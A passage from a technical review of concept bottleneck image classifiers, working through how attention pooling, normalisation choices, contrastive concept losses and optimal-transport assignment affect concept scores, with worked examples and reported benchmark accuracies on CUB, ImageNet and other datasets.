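A real photograph has many more patches. If the throat still fills one patch but there are 195 others, each with a logit of 0 and evidence of −1, the throat's weight falls to 54.6/(54.6 + 195), or about 22%. The score is 0.22 × 2 − 0.78, which is −0.34. This effect is called dilution of attention, because the throat's evidence and logit are unchanged but the 195 small weights add up to more than its one large weight.

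For a single throat patch whose logit exceeds the other N − 1 by g, the weight is

w = e^g / (e^g + N − 1),

and the score in this example is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. The throat gets half the weight when e^g equals N − 1, so with 196 patches g has to be ln 195, or about 5.3. The score turns positive a little earlier, when w passes one third at g ≈ 4.6.

| Throat's logit advantage | Weight, 4 patches | Score, 4 patches | Weight, 196 patches | Score, 196 patches |
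|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.005 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| 5.3 (ln 195) | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.82 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable when the logits are bounded. If the highest and lowest of n logits differ by δ, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all weights shrink towards zero as n grows. They also trained an attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head concentrated its weight on the right item at that size, but the weights spread out as the number of items kept doubling.

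The measured spread δ averaged 5.7 and 5.8 in two of Google's Gemma language models. With a spread of 5.7, a single throat patch among 196 could get at most about 60% of the weight. This is only a rough guide for an image model, but it suggests the gap needed here is within the normal range.

The theorem is also less of a problem for a concept predictor than for a language model, because the image grid usually has a fixed size. A model that trains on 196 patches can learn logits that suit that number. For example, doubling the length of q_k doubles every logit, which moves the throat from the second row of the table to the last. But the result then depends more on the ranking of the patches. If the branch has the highest logit by mistake, a sharp query returns almost only the branch's evidence. Veličković and colleagues also warn about large weights, which they say encourage overfitting.

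The bird's size in the image varies between photographs. Suppose a sparrow's throat covers four of the 196 patches, each with a logit of 4. Together they get 218/(218 + 192), or 53% of the weight, and the score is 0.60. From twice the distance, the throat covers one patch and the score is −0.34. The score changes sign even though the bird and the query are the same. Raising the resolution wouldn't change the score if the logits stayed the same, because the throat and background would gain patches in proportion.

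One remedy is to replace the softmax with α-entmax, a family of functions that can set weights to exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) studies this family. For α = 2, the weight of patch i is max(eᵢ − θ, 0), where eᵢ is the patch's logit and the threshold θ is chosen so that the weights add up to one. If the throat patch has a logit of 4 and all other patches have logits of 0, θ is 3 and the throat patch gets a weight of 1, whether there are three other patches or 195.

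Their tests used text. A version that also rescales the logits was trained on sequences of 64 tokens and reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens. In bird images, a sparse rule might discard too many patches. With α = 2, any patch whose logit is at least 1 below the highest gets no weight, which may suit a small area such as the throat but not stripes that run along a whole wing.

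### How a pooled score can report absence

The softmax weights for each query always add up to one, even when the concept isn't visible. If a sparrow has its back to the camera, the "white throat" query still distributes its full weight over the image. The total weight therefore doesn't show whether a concept is present.

The attention weights only determine how much each patch's evidence counts, and that evidence can be negative. Suppose the bird in the four-patch example has a red throat, so the throat patch has evidence of −2 for "white throat" and the other three have −1 each. The attention logits are still 4, 0, 0 and 0, since the patch still shows a throat. The score is 0.948 × (−2) − 3 × 0.017, or about −1.95, so the concept scores low even though the throat patch gets a high weight. If the throat is hidden and all four patches have evidence of −1, the score is −1 whatever the weights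 are, because they sum to 1.

A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so the pooled evidence can be positive only if at least one token has positive evidence. But one such token is enough if its logit is high, so sharp attention has the same weakness as max pooling. For example, a pale pebble with evidence of 2 and a logit of 4 would get the same score as the white throat.

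### The contrastive concept loss

A common way to train concept scores is binary cross-entropy, which treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question. Zhong and colleagues object that this ignores how concepts exclude one another, since a throat that is entirely white can't also be entirely black. Their alternative, concept contrastive optimisation, trains the scores relative to each other. When an image has several true concepts, a contrastive loss usually takes the form

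L_con = −(1/|P|) Σ_{k∈P} log [ exp(s_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ].

Here P is the set of concepts that count as true for the image, |P| is the size of that set, and j runs over all concepts. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences.

Suppose "white throat" is the only true concept and scores 0.5, while "black throat" scores 0.4 and "red belly" scores 0. With a τ of 0.1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If the score for "black throat" drops to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02, with the score for "white throat" unchanged. Lowering the score for "black throat" would also reduce binary cross-entropy, but it would do so even if "white throat" scored lower still.

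Such a loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning, just as in Label-free CBM. A low score means only that other concepts fit the image better. Any errors in P also affect the scores the model learns. CoAt-CBM's concept bank lists its phrases by class, and if P is the list for the image's class, training will raise the score for "white throat" even for a sparrow seen from behind.

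CoAt-CBM trains both predictors together, with a default weight λ of 0.5 on the concept loss. On CUB, replacing the contrastive loss with binary cross-entropy lowered class accuracy from 89.13% to 86.80%. Accuracy changed little as λ went from 0 to 0.9, so the gap is probably due to binary cross-entropy lowering accuracy rather than the contrastive loss raising it. Zhong and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the highest-scoring phrases fitted each image, and 72.5% passed with the contrastive loss, compared with 65.3% with binary cross-entropy.

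### Replacing the attention, and sharing the queries

To find out how much the attention contributes, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with an adapter and with LoRA, two other ways of adapting the same CLIP backbone. An adapter is a small trainable network attached to a pretrained one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and adds to each a trainable matrix that is the product of two thin ones. Neither method selects patches separately for each concept. The datasets include DTD, which has images of textures, and SKIN-40, which has images of skin diseases.

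| Class accuracy | Adapter | LoRA | Concept-wise attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 85.97% | 85.78% | 89.13% |
| DTD | 81.68% | 81.56% | 84.75% |
| SKIN-40 | 80.00% | 74.00% | 82.50% |
| Food-101 | 97.06% | 96.77% | 97.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.14% | 87.82% | 89.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.03% | 98.17% | 98.51% |

Attention performs best on all six datasets, by 3.2 percentage points on CUB and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The gain on CUB's bird images fits the idea that each query finds a small part of the image. The 3.1-point gain on DTD's textures is harder to explain this way, because a waffled or interlaced surface typically fills the frame, leaving little to find. Some of the benefit must come from something other than picking out small regions.

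In a second test, several concepts shared one query and therefore one attention map. The top row gives the number of queries as a percentage of the number of concepts, so at 1% about a hundred concepts share each query.

| Class accuracy | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73.47% | 86.28% | 87.87% | 89.13% |
| DTD | 65.25% | 79.43% | 83.45% | 84.75% |
| SKIN-40 | 58.00% | 75.25% | 79.75% | 82.50% |
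| Food-101 | 94.98% | 96.12% | 97.09% | 97.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.33% | 87.06% | 88.39% | 89.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.36% | 97.57% | 97.73% | 98.51% |

Accuracy rises at every step on every dataset, but on CUB the first step, from 1% to 10%, accounts for 12.8 of the 15.7 points gained. With ten concepts per query, the model already beats a plain linear classifier on CLIP's features, which reaches 85.48%.

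The 1% column is harder to interpret. Its resemblance to a single global embedding does not fully explain the result, because the linear classifier also uses a single embedding and does 12 points better. A more likely cause is that the concept loss requires one shared vector to match about a hundred different phrases, while the rest of the model can do little to compensate. *ML-Decoder* also lets a query serve several classes, mainly to save computation when there are very many classes, but it has no text vectors to match.

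### Could added parameters explain the gain?

A model with more trainable weights often does better, regardless of what the weights are for. With CLIP ViT-L/14, whose tokens have 1,024 components, CoAt-CBM's key matrix alone adds about 2.1 million weights, and each query adds another 2,048. With a thousand concepts, going from 10% to 100% of the queries would raise the number of query weights from about 0.2 million to 2 million. Adding queries therefore also adds capacity, and Zhong and colleagues don't report parameter counts alongside the two tests.

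Extra training capacity can make that much difference. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, used the same CLIP backbone with equal-weight pooling and no concept queries. Their model's accuracy on CUB was 75.5% when the whole backbone was frozen and 85.9% when they trained its last transformer block, which has roughly 12.6 million weights. This 10.4-point difference is more than three times the gap between CoAt-CBM's attention and its adapter.

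However, the adapter and LoRA also add trainable weights, and they beat the linear classifier on CUB by half a point or less, so more capacity alone evidently doesn't guarantee a gain. Those modules may differ in size from the attention module, though, and LoRA scored 74.00% on SKIN-40, 5 points below the linear classifier, which suggests that it overfitted or had poor settings.

Experiments with ordinary classifiers distinguish the two explanations better. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* tested many ways of pooling frozen patch tokens on ImageNet. Its most detailed results use MAE, a backbone trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. The experiment below switches the attention and the value matrix on and off separately.

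| ImageNet accuracy, frozen MAE backbone | Without value matrix | With value matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Attention with 12 queries | 72.1% | 75.1% |

Parameter count can't explain the attention classifier's higher accuracy. The value matrix accounts for most of the added parameters but contributes only 1.3 points on its own, while attention alone contributes 5.4. A single query without either matrix adds just 768 weights and raises accuracy to 71.7%. Another version of the attention classifier reached 70.3% with little more than 200,000 trainable parameters, while a linear classifier on the class token reached 67.7% with almost four times as many.

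The evidence is weaker for CLIP, which did learn a global embedding. Attention with 32 queries raised its ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 83.4%, while trainable parameters grew from 0.8 to 2.1 million. Attention and LoRA also seem to help in different ways. On MAE, combining the two reached 77.0% with 850,000 parameters, higher than either achieved alone with more parameters.

Selecting patches probably accounts for part of CoAt-CBM's 3-point lead on CUB, but these tests don't measure how much. One control would keep the value matrix, the text vectors and the loss, but fix every attention weight at 1/257. A second could use one query for all concepts and enlarge the value matrix until the total number of parameters matched CoAt-CBM's.

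### Images that query texts

CoAt-CBM uses a concept to query the image. The Concept Complement Bottleneck Model, which Wang, Hou and Chen introduced in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024), instead uses image features to query the concepts' texts.

A convolutional network first turns a scan or a photograph of a skin lesion into one global embedding. For each concept k, a separate linear layer, the concept adapter, turns this embedding into a query Q_k. The keys and values come from ClinicalBERT, a frozen language model for medical text, which gives each concept name a vector tⱼ. With a single attention head, the weights are

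A_{k,j} = exp(Q_k · tⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(Q_k · tₗ / √d),

where j and l run over concepts, not patches. The output for concept k is Σⱼ A_{k,j} tⱼ, a weighted average of text vectors, and a separate linear layer with weights f_k and a constant b_k turns it into the score:

s_k = Σⱼ A_{k,j} (f_k · tⱼ) + b_k.

The products f_k · tⱼ are fixed after training, so the image can change only the weights. For the dermatology dataset Derm7pt, which has seven concepts, the score for "blue-whitish veil" is a weighted average of seven fixed numbers plus a constant. This score depends partly on how well the adapter's output matches the texts for other concepts, such as "irregular streaks".

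These weights also can't show where the veil is, because the network discards information about position before it applies attention. Wang and colleagues instead draw their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a separate method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image influenced an output.

The "complement" in the name refers to additional, unnamed concepts. The model learns a vector for each of them instead of using a text embedding, and the label predictor uses their scores together with those of the named concepts. Wang and colleagues found that having as many unnamed concepts as diagnoses generally worked best. A penalty keeps the unnamed concepts' vectors different from the named ones and from each other. This penalty improved diagnosis on all four of their datasets but made the named concepts less accurate.

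On 827 Derm7pt images of melanomas and ordinary moles, the model's AUC was 0.940 for the diagnosis and 0.839 for the concepts. On 254 ultrasound images of breast tumours, its concept AUC was 0.778, about 7 points higher than an ordinary concept bottleneck model's. Wang and colleagues attribute the better concept scores to the adapters, which give every concept its own features. In their ablations, they vary the unnamed concepts and the penalty but never remove the attention, so the adapters might do as well without it.

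## Attention weights used as the concept score

CoAt-CBM uses attention weights only to select patches, then determines whether a concept is present by comparing the selected content with a text vector. Several other models skip this comparison and use the attention weights themselves as the concept score. For the concept "white throat", for example, a large weight on a patch means that the patch shows a white throat.

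In CoAt-CBM, the query for "white throat" can give a large weight to a patch showing a red throat, because the evidence from that patch will be negative. If the attention weight is itself the score, the query must give a small weight to that patch, and to every patch of an image with no visible throat.

### Normalising over patches or over concepts

A softmax over patches makes each concept's weights add up to 1 in every image, so neither their total nor their average can serve as the score. If no patch resembles a white throat, every logit might be lower by 5, but the weights would be the same. The largest weight varies between images, but it measures how much one patch stands out from the others. If a throat fills four equally clear patches, each gets a weight of at most 0.25, while a throat in a single patch can get almost 1.

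One alternative is a softmax over concepts, which makes the weights at each patch add up to 1. Another is to apply a sigmoid to each logit separately, so that no sum is fixed. Suppose a model has only two concepts, "white throat" and "striped wing", and a logit is 2 where a patch shows the concept and −2 where it doesn't. One photograph has three patches, showing the throat, the wing and a branch. In a second photograph the bird faces away, so its back replaces the throat. The weights for "white throat" are:

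| Normalisation | Throat, wing, branch | Total | Back, wing, branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over patches | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Softmax over concepts | 0.98, 0.02, 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50, 0.02, 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.36 |

Only the sigmoid lets the total approach zero. The softmax over concepts lowers the total when the throat disappears, but the branch's weights must still sum to 1 across two concepts it doesn't show. With a hundred concepts, each would get only 0.01 from the branch.

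### BotCL and concepts without labels

The Bottleneck Concept Learner, or BotCL, uses the sigmoid. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, compute the weight of patch i for concept k as

a_{k,i} = σ(Q(q_k) · K(pᵢ)),

where σ is the sigmoid, q_k is the concept query, and Q and K are small three-layer networks. The patch feature pᵢ comes from a ResNet and includes a vector for its position. The concept score is

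s_k = tanh(Σᵢ a_{k,i}).

The tanh function maps a sum of zero to 0 and large sums to almost 1. A single linear layer then predicts the class from the scores. The *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) explain the choice of normalisation. In natural images, a colour and a texture can occupy the same patch, so one concept's weight there shouldn't reduce another's. For handwritten digits, where overlap is less likely, BotCL multiplies the sigmoid by a softmax over concepts.

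Because the score depends on a sum, many small weights can have the same effect as one large weight. The ResNet produces a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patches. If all 49 logits are −6, the score is 0.12. If they are all −3, the score is 0.98, even though every weight is below 0.05 and the attention map looks almost blank.

The score also depends on area. One patch with an attention weight of 1 gives a score of 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give more than 0.99. During training, a quantisation loss pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they increased the weight of this loss. They suggest that the scores had been carrying extra information, such as the area a concept covers.

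BotCL has no concept labels, so it starts with a fixed number of queries and learns from the class labels what each should respond to. Besides the class loss, it uses a contrastive loss, which is computed by rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1 and taking the dot product of two images' score vectors. This loss pushes the product up if the images belong to the same class and down if they don't. Two further losses use the attention-weighted sum of patch features, which isn't used to compute the score. One makes these features similar across the images in which a concept is active, and the other makes them different between concepts.

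With 50 concepts and a ResNet-18 backbone, BotCL reached 74.0% accuracy on the CUB birds, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. On the first 200 ImageNet classes, it reached 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for the classifier. These are old results on a small network, but they showed that summed attention weights could be the label predictor's only input without lowering accuracy. However, the number of concepts needs tuning, and training failed with 300 or more.

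The learned concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the images with the highest scores for each concept, see where the attention falls and choose a description. Wang and colleagues tested this with 30 online participants and 20 concepts from a model trained on 50 bird species. Participants chose terms for body part, colour, texture, action and background, or answered that they saw nothing consistent. They found something to name in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Agreement between participants was also close to that for hand-marked regions.

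The concepts were less distinct from one another. BotCL scored 0.549 on a measure of how much the answers for different concepts overlapped, where lower is better. That is slightly closer to the score for random scribbles (0.574) than to the score for hand-marked regions (0.512). In a separate test on artificial images of geometric shapes, a single concept often covered several shapes. A name that fits a concept's highest-scoring images may therefore be wrong for other images, and the user study didn't check those other images.

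### The Concept Transformer

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, had already used attention weights as scores, but with named concepts and a softmax over concepts. In their Concept Transformer, each concept has a learned vector, and every patch token acts as a query that attends to these vectors. Since the logit e_{k,i} is a scaled dot product between patch i and concept k, it makes no difference which of the two is called the query. What matters is that the softmax runs over concepts:

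a_{k,i} = exp(e_{k,i}) / Σⱼ exp(e_{j,i}),

where j runs over all concepts. The score s_k is the average weight over the N patches, and the logit of class m is a weighted sum of the scores:

s_k = (1/N) Σᵢ a_{k,i},  ℓ_m = Σ_k s_k β_{k,m}.

The weights β_{k,m} come from the concept's value vector and an output matrix. Both are fixed after training, so this is an ordinary linear label predictor.

Averaging over patches gives very low scores to concepts that describe small parts. Suppose a throat covers four of 196 patches, each of those patches gives "white throat" a weight of almost 1, and every other patch divides its weight equally among 100 concepts. The score is then about 0.03, compared with 0.01 if the throat is hidden. If the bird is twice as far away and its throat covers one patch, the score is 0.015. The label predictor has to separate species using these small differences.

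For concepts that describe the whole bird, such as its size, a second module attends from the class token instead of the patches. True concepts also share a fixed total of attention weight in this module, so if a bird is both small and mostly yellow, the two scores can't both exceed 0.5.

The concepts get their names from supervision. Rigotti and colleagues add to the class loss a penalty,

λ Σ (a_{k,i} − h_{k,i})²,

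where the target h_{k,i} encodes whether patch i shows concept k. This requires the locations of concepts as well as their labels. They kept 108 of CUB's attributes and used a vision transformer as the backbone. Accuracy was 88.0% with the penalty and 76.9% without it, so the annotations also helped the model recognise species.

### What the guarantee of faithfulness covers

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Rigotti and colleagues claim that their scores are faithful by design and prove a proposition to support this. Let m be the class for which concept k has its largest weight β_{k,m}. Setting s_k to zero while leaving the other scores unchanged must lower the probability of class m.

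The probability of class m is 1 / Σ_n exp(ℓ_n − ℓ_m), where n runs over all classes. Removing concept k raises each difference ℓ_n − ℓ_m by s_k(β_{k,m} − β_{k,n}). This increase is positive for every class other than m, so the denominator grows and the probability of class m falls.

This argument requires only positive scores and a linear label predictor, not attention. The same guarantee therefore holds for a concept bottleneck model that computes sigmoid scores from one global embedding and passes them to a linear label predictor.

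The proposition also keeps the other scores fixed, but the Concept Transformer's scores within each module always add up to 1. Suppose "white throat" and "striped wing" each have a score of 0.5, with weights of 2 and 4 for white-throated sparrow and 0 for house sparrow. White-throated sparrow's logit is 3. If shade covers the throat and the scores become 0.1 and 0.9, the logit rises to 3.8, so white-throated sparrow becomes more probable even though the score for "white throat" has dropped.

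The experiments also differ from the proof in using several attention heads. Each head has its own weights and values, but the published code averages the weights over heads before returning them as the explanation. That average doesn't fully determine the class, because averaging discards which head each weight came from.

More importantly, the proposition also omits the step from pixels to weights. It would still hold if a backbone recognised the species from the bird's head and then gave "white throat" a large weight at the throat, or anywhere else.

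In a test that involved the pixels, Rigotti and colleagues started with no patches and added them in order of the largest weight each had for any concept. The share of birds recognised reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when they added patches at random. This shows that the weights are related to what the model uses. But weights that only separated the bird from the sky would also beat a random order, and because the test used the largest weight over all concepts, it can't show whether "white throat" depended on the throat. In a single example, they recoloured a red cardinal blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the predicted species changed to indigo bunting. This is better evidence about colour, but they had recoloured the whole bird, not just its forehead.

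Hong, Park and Pavlic (2023), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, showed that the wrong concept can get the highest attention weight even when the predicted class is right. They trained a Concept Transformer on CIFAR-100, with the 100 everyday classes as concepts and 20 broader groups as the classes to predict. The model chose the right group for 92.1% of images but gave the right concept the highest weight for only 73.3%. So for at least 18.8% of images, it predicted the right group but gave a wrong concept the highest weight. For example, it correctly classified a picture of a boy as "people", but its highest-scoring concept was "baby". The class loss doesn't discourage this mistake, because both concepts belong to the same group.

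### Slots that compete for patches

Hong, Park and Pavlic attributed such errors partly to the Concept Transformer's use of the same concept vector for every image. Their own model, the Concept-Centric Transformer, adjusts the vectors to each image with slot attention. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, developed this method to separate the objects in a scene without labels. A slot is a vector that comes to represent one object, or in this case one concept. Each round has three steps:

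1. Compute a logit for every slot and patch, and take a softmax over slots. If one slot gets most of a patch's weight, little is left for the others.
2. Divide each slot's weights by their total over the patches, and use the results to average the patch values.
3. Update the slot from this average with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of the old vector to keep.

*When Slots Compete* (2026) compares this to soft k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres. BotCL cites both slot attention and *SCOUTER* (2020), an image classifier that uses a variant of it, as bases for its design. But on natural images, BotCL's separate sigmoids remove the competition between slots.

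The second step makes each slot's weights add up to 1 over the patches, so they can't be used to score whether a concept is present. The Concept-Centric Transformer therefore applies attention a second time, in the same way as the Concept Transformer but with the updated slots in place of fixed concept vectors. The average weights from this second round of attention are the concept scores.

Hong, Park and Pavlic argue that their model inherits the faithfulness guarantee. The guarantee holds for a single image, but the concept scores alone no longer determine the class, because the weights β_{k,m} depend on the slots' contents, which now vary from image to image. Two photographs with identical concept scores can therefore get different classes, so information about the image can bypass the bottleneck.

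On CUB, the best version reached 91.2% accuracy with concept labels and 90.9% without them, while the Concept Transformer dropped from 86.4% to 75.4% without them. Some of the best version's higher accuracy may come from its large backbone, which has 197 million parameters. But removing the labels barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that the slots can pass on what the classifier needs whether or not they match named concepts.

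The slots improved the concepts on CIFAR-100, where the correct concept ranked first for 83.4% of images and the correct group for 93.0%. On the first 200 ImageNet classes, without concept labels, the model reached 83.7%, compared with 83.3% for the plain backbone and 27.0% for a Concept Transformer. The original form of slot attention, which starts from random slots, reached only 76.3%. A later variant gave the best results.

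### Bi-ICE

In *Bi-ICE*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024) kept the same two stages, which they call concept binding and broadcast. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026. The name stands for bi-directional interaction between concept and input embeddings. The patches update the concept vectors, which then update the patches.

With a large vision transformer, Bi-ICE reached 90.3% on CUB with concept annotations and 90.1% without, compared with 87.7% for the same backbone with an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet it reached 76.4%, 0.1 points below its backbone. When Hong, Kim and colleagues removed unnamed concepts from a model trained on 50 bird species, accuracy dropped faster if they removed the highest-scoring concepts first than if they chose at random. Like the proposition, this experiment tests the step from scores to class.

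The formulas for both models write the second softmax as running over patches, which is probably a mistake. A softmax over patches would make every concept's average weight 1/N in every image. Elsewhere, Bi-ICE's definitions require the weights at each patch to add up to 1 over the concepts, and its published example fits this. At one patch on the leg of a Brandt's cormorant, "black leg" has a weight of 0.66 and "grey leg" 0.31, which leaves 0.03 for all the other concepts. The patch does contain some grey, but because the concepts compete for weight, a low weight for "grey leg" could mean either that there was little grey or that black was more prominent.

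### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers had already argued over this question for language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as the change in the output when one word is removed, and found no consistent correlation. They also tried shuffling the learned weights and searching for weights that differed from them as much as possible but left the output nearly unchanged. Such alternatives were often easy to find. They argued that if two very different attention maps lead to the same prediction, it is hard to say that either explains it.

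Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation need not be the only one possible. They also questioned whether the alternative weights were realistic, since Jain and Wallace had altered them after training instead of having a model learn them. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises their results as showing that the adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. This answers the claim that any weights would do, but it doesn't show that the learned weights identify the words that mattered.

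Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps help people, using only tasks in which the weights correlated with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with human participants that the maps failed as explanations even in these tasks. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights don't directly determine a model's output, but find them useful in combination with other information, such as gradients that measure how the output responds to each weight.

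The objection applies only partly to models that use attention weights as scores. In BotCL and the single-head Concept Transformer, the total weight for each concept fully determines its effect on the class, so very different totals would not, in general, give the same predictions.

BotCL adds up a concept's attention weights and the Concept Transformer averages them, so shuffling the weights among the patches doesn't change the concept's score. The "white throat" map could move from the throat to the branch without changing the predicted species. In CoAt-CBM, the same shuffle would usually change the score, because each weight multiplies the content of a particular patch.

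The location of the map's peak is therefore meaningful only if each weight depends on the content of its own patch. The ResNet features in BotCL and the transformer tokens in the Concept Transformer contain information from beyond their own patches. Penalising weights in the wrong place, as Rigotti and colleagues do, can move the peak to the throat, but the token there may still encode the species. Testing for that requires changing the image, for example by masking the throat and checking whether the score falls.

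## Scores from patch-by-concept maps

Attention models compare every patch with every concept, then normalise the results. In other models, these comparisons are the concept predictor's main output. The comparisons form a patch-by-concept matrix M, where M_{i,k} is the similarity between patch i and concept k. Each row gives one patch's similarity to every concept. Arranging the "white throat" column on the image grid gives a heatmap for that concept.

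A model has to fill this matrix and then reduce each column to one score. The simplest way to fill it is a 1×1 convolution, a layer that applies the same concept weights at every position:

M_{i,k} = w_k · pᵢ + b_k.

If the model averages each column of the map, the resulting score is the same as applying a linear head to the average patch embedding. Such a model can differ from one that uses a global embedding only if training also applies a loss to the map's individual entries, which requires a target for each patch.

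Yan and colleagues' model, EA-CBM, uses this average and takes its local targets from hand-drawn masks. One of its losses raises a concept's entries inside the annotated part and lowers them outside it. The loss weights the two areas equally, so a large background doesn't outweigh a small part such as the throat. But masks take a lot of work to draw, and several other models get their local targets from CLIP instead.

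### Targets from red circles

CLIP gives one vector per image, so it has no ready-made similarity between a text and a place. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, worked around this by drawing on the image. Earlier research had found that a red circle makes CLIP's embedding reflect the circled region more strongly while keeping the surrounding context. Their model, SALF-CBM (spatially-aware and label-free), uses this in five steps:

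1. Make 49 copies of each training image, each with a red circle at a different position on a 7 by 7 grid. The circles have a radius of 32 pixels.
2. Embed every copy with CLIP and compute its cosine similarity with each concept's text. This gives a target P_{n,i,k} for image n, position i and concept k.
3. Run the original image through the backbone, resize the feature map to 7 by 7, and apply a 1×1 convolution to get M.
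4. Train the convolution to match the targets, using Label-free CBM's cubed cosine loss separately for each concept and position.
5. Pool each concept's map into a score, and train a linear label predictor on the scores.

The CUB training set needs about 294,000 circled copies, but only once. At test time, the model runs the backbone once per image and doesn't need CLIP. If the pooling in step 5 is a plain average, SALF-CBM computes its scores with the same formula and the same number of weights as Label-free CBM. In that case, the only difference is that each concept has 49 targets per image instead of one.

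These targets are less local than they look. On an image 224 pixels wide, a circle encloses about 6% of the image, three times the area of a throat that fills four of 196 patches. CLIP also still embeds the whole image. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP's "long tail" score depends on the species rather than the visible tail. This bias could persist in all 49 copies.

The loss also discards some local information, because it standardises each list of similarities over the training images, separately for each position. Suppose CLIP's similarity with "white throat" is always 0.05 higher at the centre than in a corner. Subtracting each position's mean removes that difference, so the loss doesn't directly require the map to peak where CLIP's did. It also removes constant differences between concepts. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* that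 SALF-CBM can't determine which concept is most likely to be present in a given region.

The table compares SALF-CBM with Label-free CBM and the backbone alone. "Sparse" means each class may use only a few inputs. The backbone is a ResNet-18 for CUB and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and for Places365, a dataset of scenes.

| Class accuracy | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
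| Label-free CBM, sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Backbone, not sparse | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| SALF-CBM, not sparse | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

The local targets add about three points over Label-free CBM on scenes and everyday objects but only 0.04 on birds, where small parts should matter most. Perhaps the 49 copies help mainly by giving a less noisy target than a single image does.

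Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested the heatmaps on 4,276 ImageNet images with outlines of the main object. For this test, they replaced the concepts with phrases such as "an image of a goose", so the results concern whole objects, not parts. SALF-CBM's maps had an average IoU of 58.3% with the object, compared with 55.8% for FullGrad, the best of six methods that explain an ordinary classifier. FullGrad had the higher average precision, at 88.4% compared with 85.3% for SALF-CBM.

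A person can edit SALF-CBM's maps instead of its scores. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. Benou and Riklin Raviv corrected the prediction by raising the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" by 1 over the lights. With average pooling, though, the location of the edit does not affect the predicted class, because adding 1 to any five of the 49 cells raises the concept's score by 5/49.

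SALF-CBM also works with a vision transformer. One version appends the class token z to every patch token pᵢ and matches the accuracy of the plain backbone when the label predictor isn't sparse. Each entry of the map then has the form u_k · pᵢ + v_k · z. The second term is a global score, the same at every position, so it can change the prediction without changing the pattern of the heatmap.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses the same circle technique to locate 25 concepts for each class, typically also on a 7 by 7 grid.

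### Assigning patches by optimal transport

In SALF-CBM, each entry of the matrix is independent of the others, so a patch can match every concept or none. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng et al., 2025) instead treats the matrix as an assignment problem. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the most efficient way to move material from a set of sources to a set of destinations. In the paper's model, DOT-CBM, the sources are patches and the destinations are concepts.

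The patch tokens come from DINOv2 and the concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder. Because these two spaces were never aligned, an adapter transforms each side first. The cost of matching patch i with concept k is d_{i,k} = 1 − cos(pᵢ, t_k). The model then finds the matrix Q of non-negative amounts that minimises

Σ_{i,k} q_{i,k} d_{i,k} − ε H(Q),

subject to Σ_k q_{i,k} = θᵢ for every patch and Σᵢ q_{i,k} = γ_k for every concept.

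Here θᵢ is the total amount that patch i must send out, γ_k is the total amount that concept k must receive, and each set of totals adds up to 1. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is higher when the entries of Q are more even, so a larger ε gives a more even assignment.

The entropy term makes the problem easy to solve with Sinkhorn iterations, which start from the matrix exp(−d_{i,k}/ε). Each iteration scales every row i to sum to θᵢ, then every column k to sum to γ_k. Scaling the columns changes the row sums, so the two steps repeat until both conditions hold closely enough.

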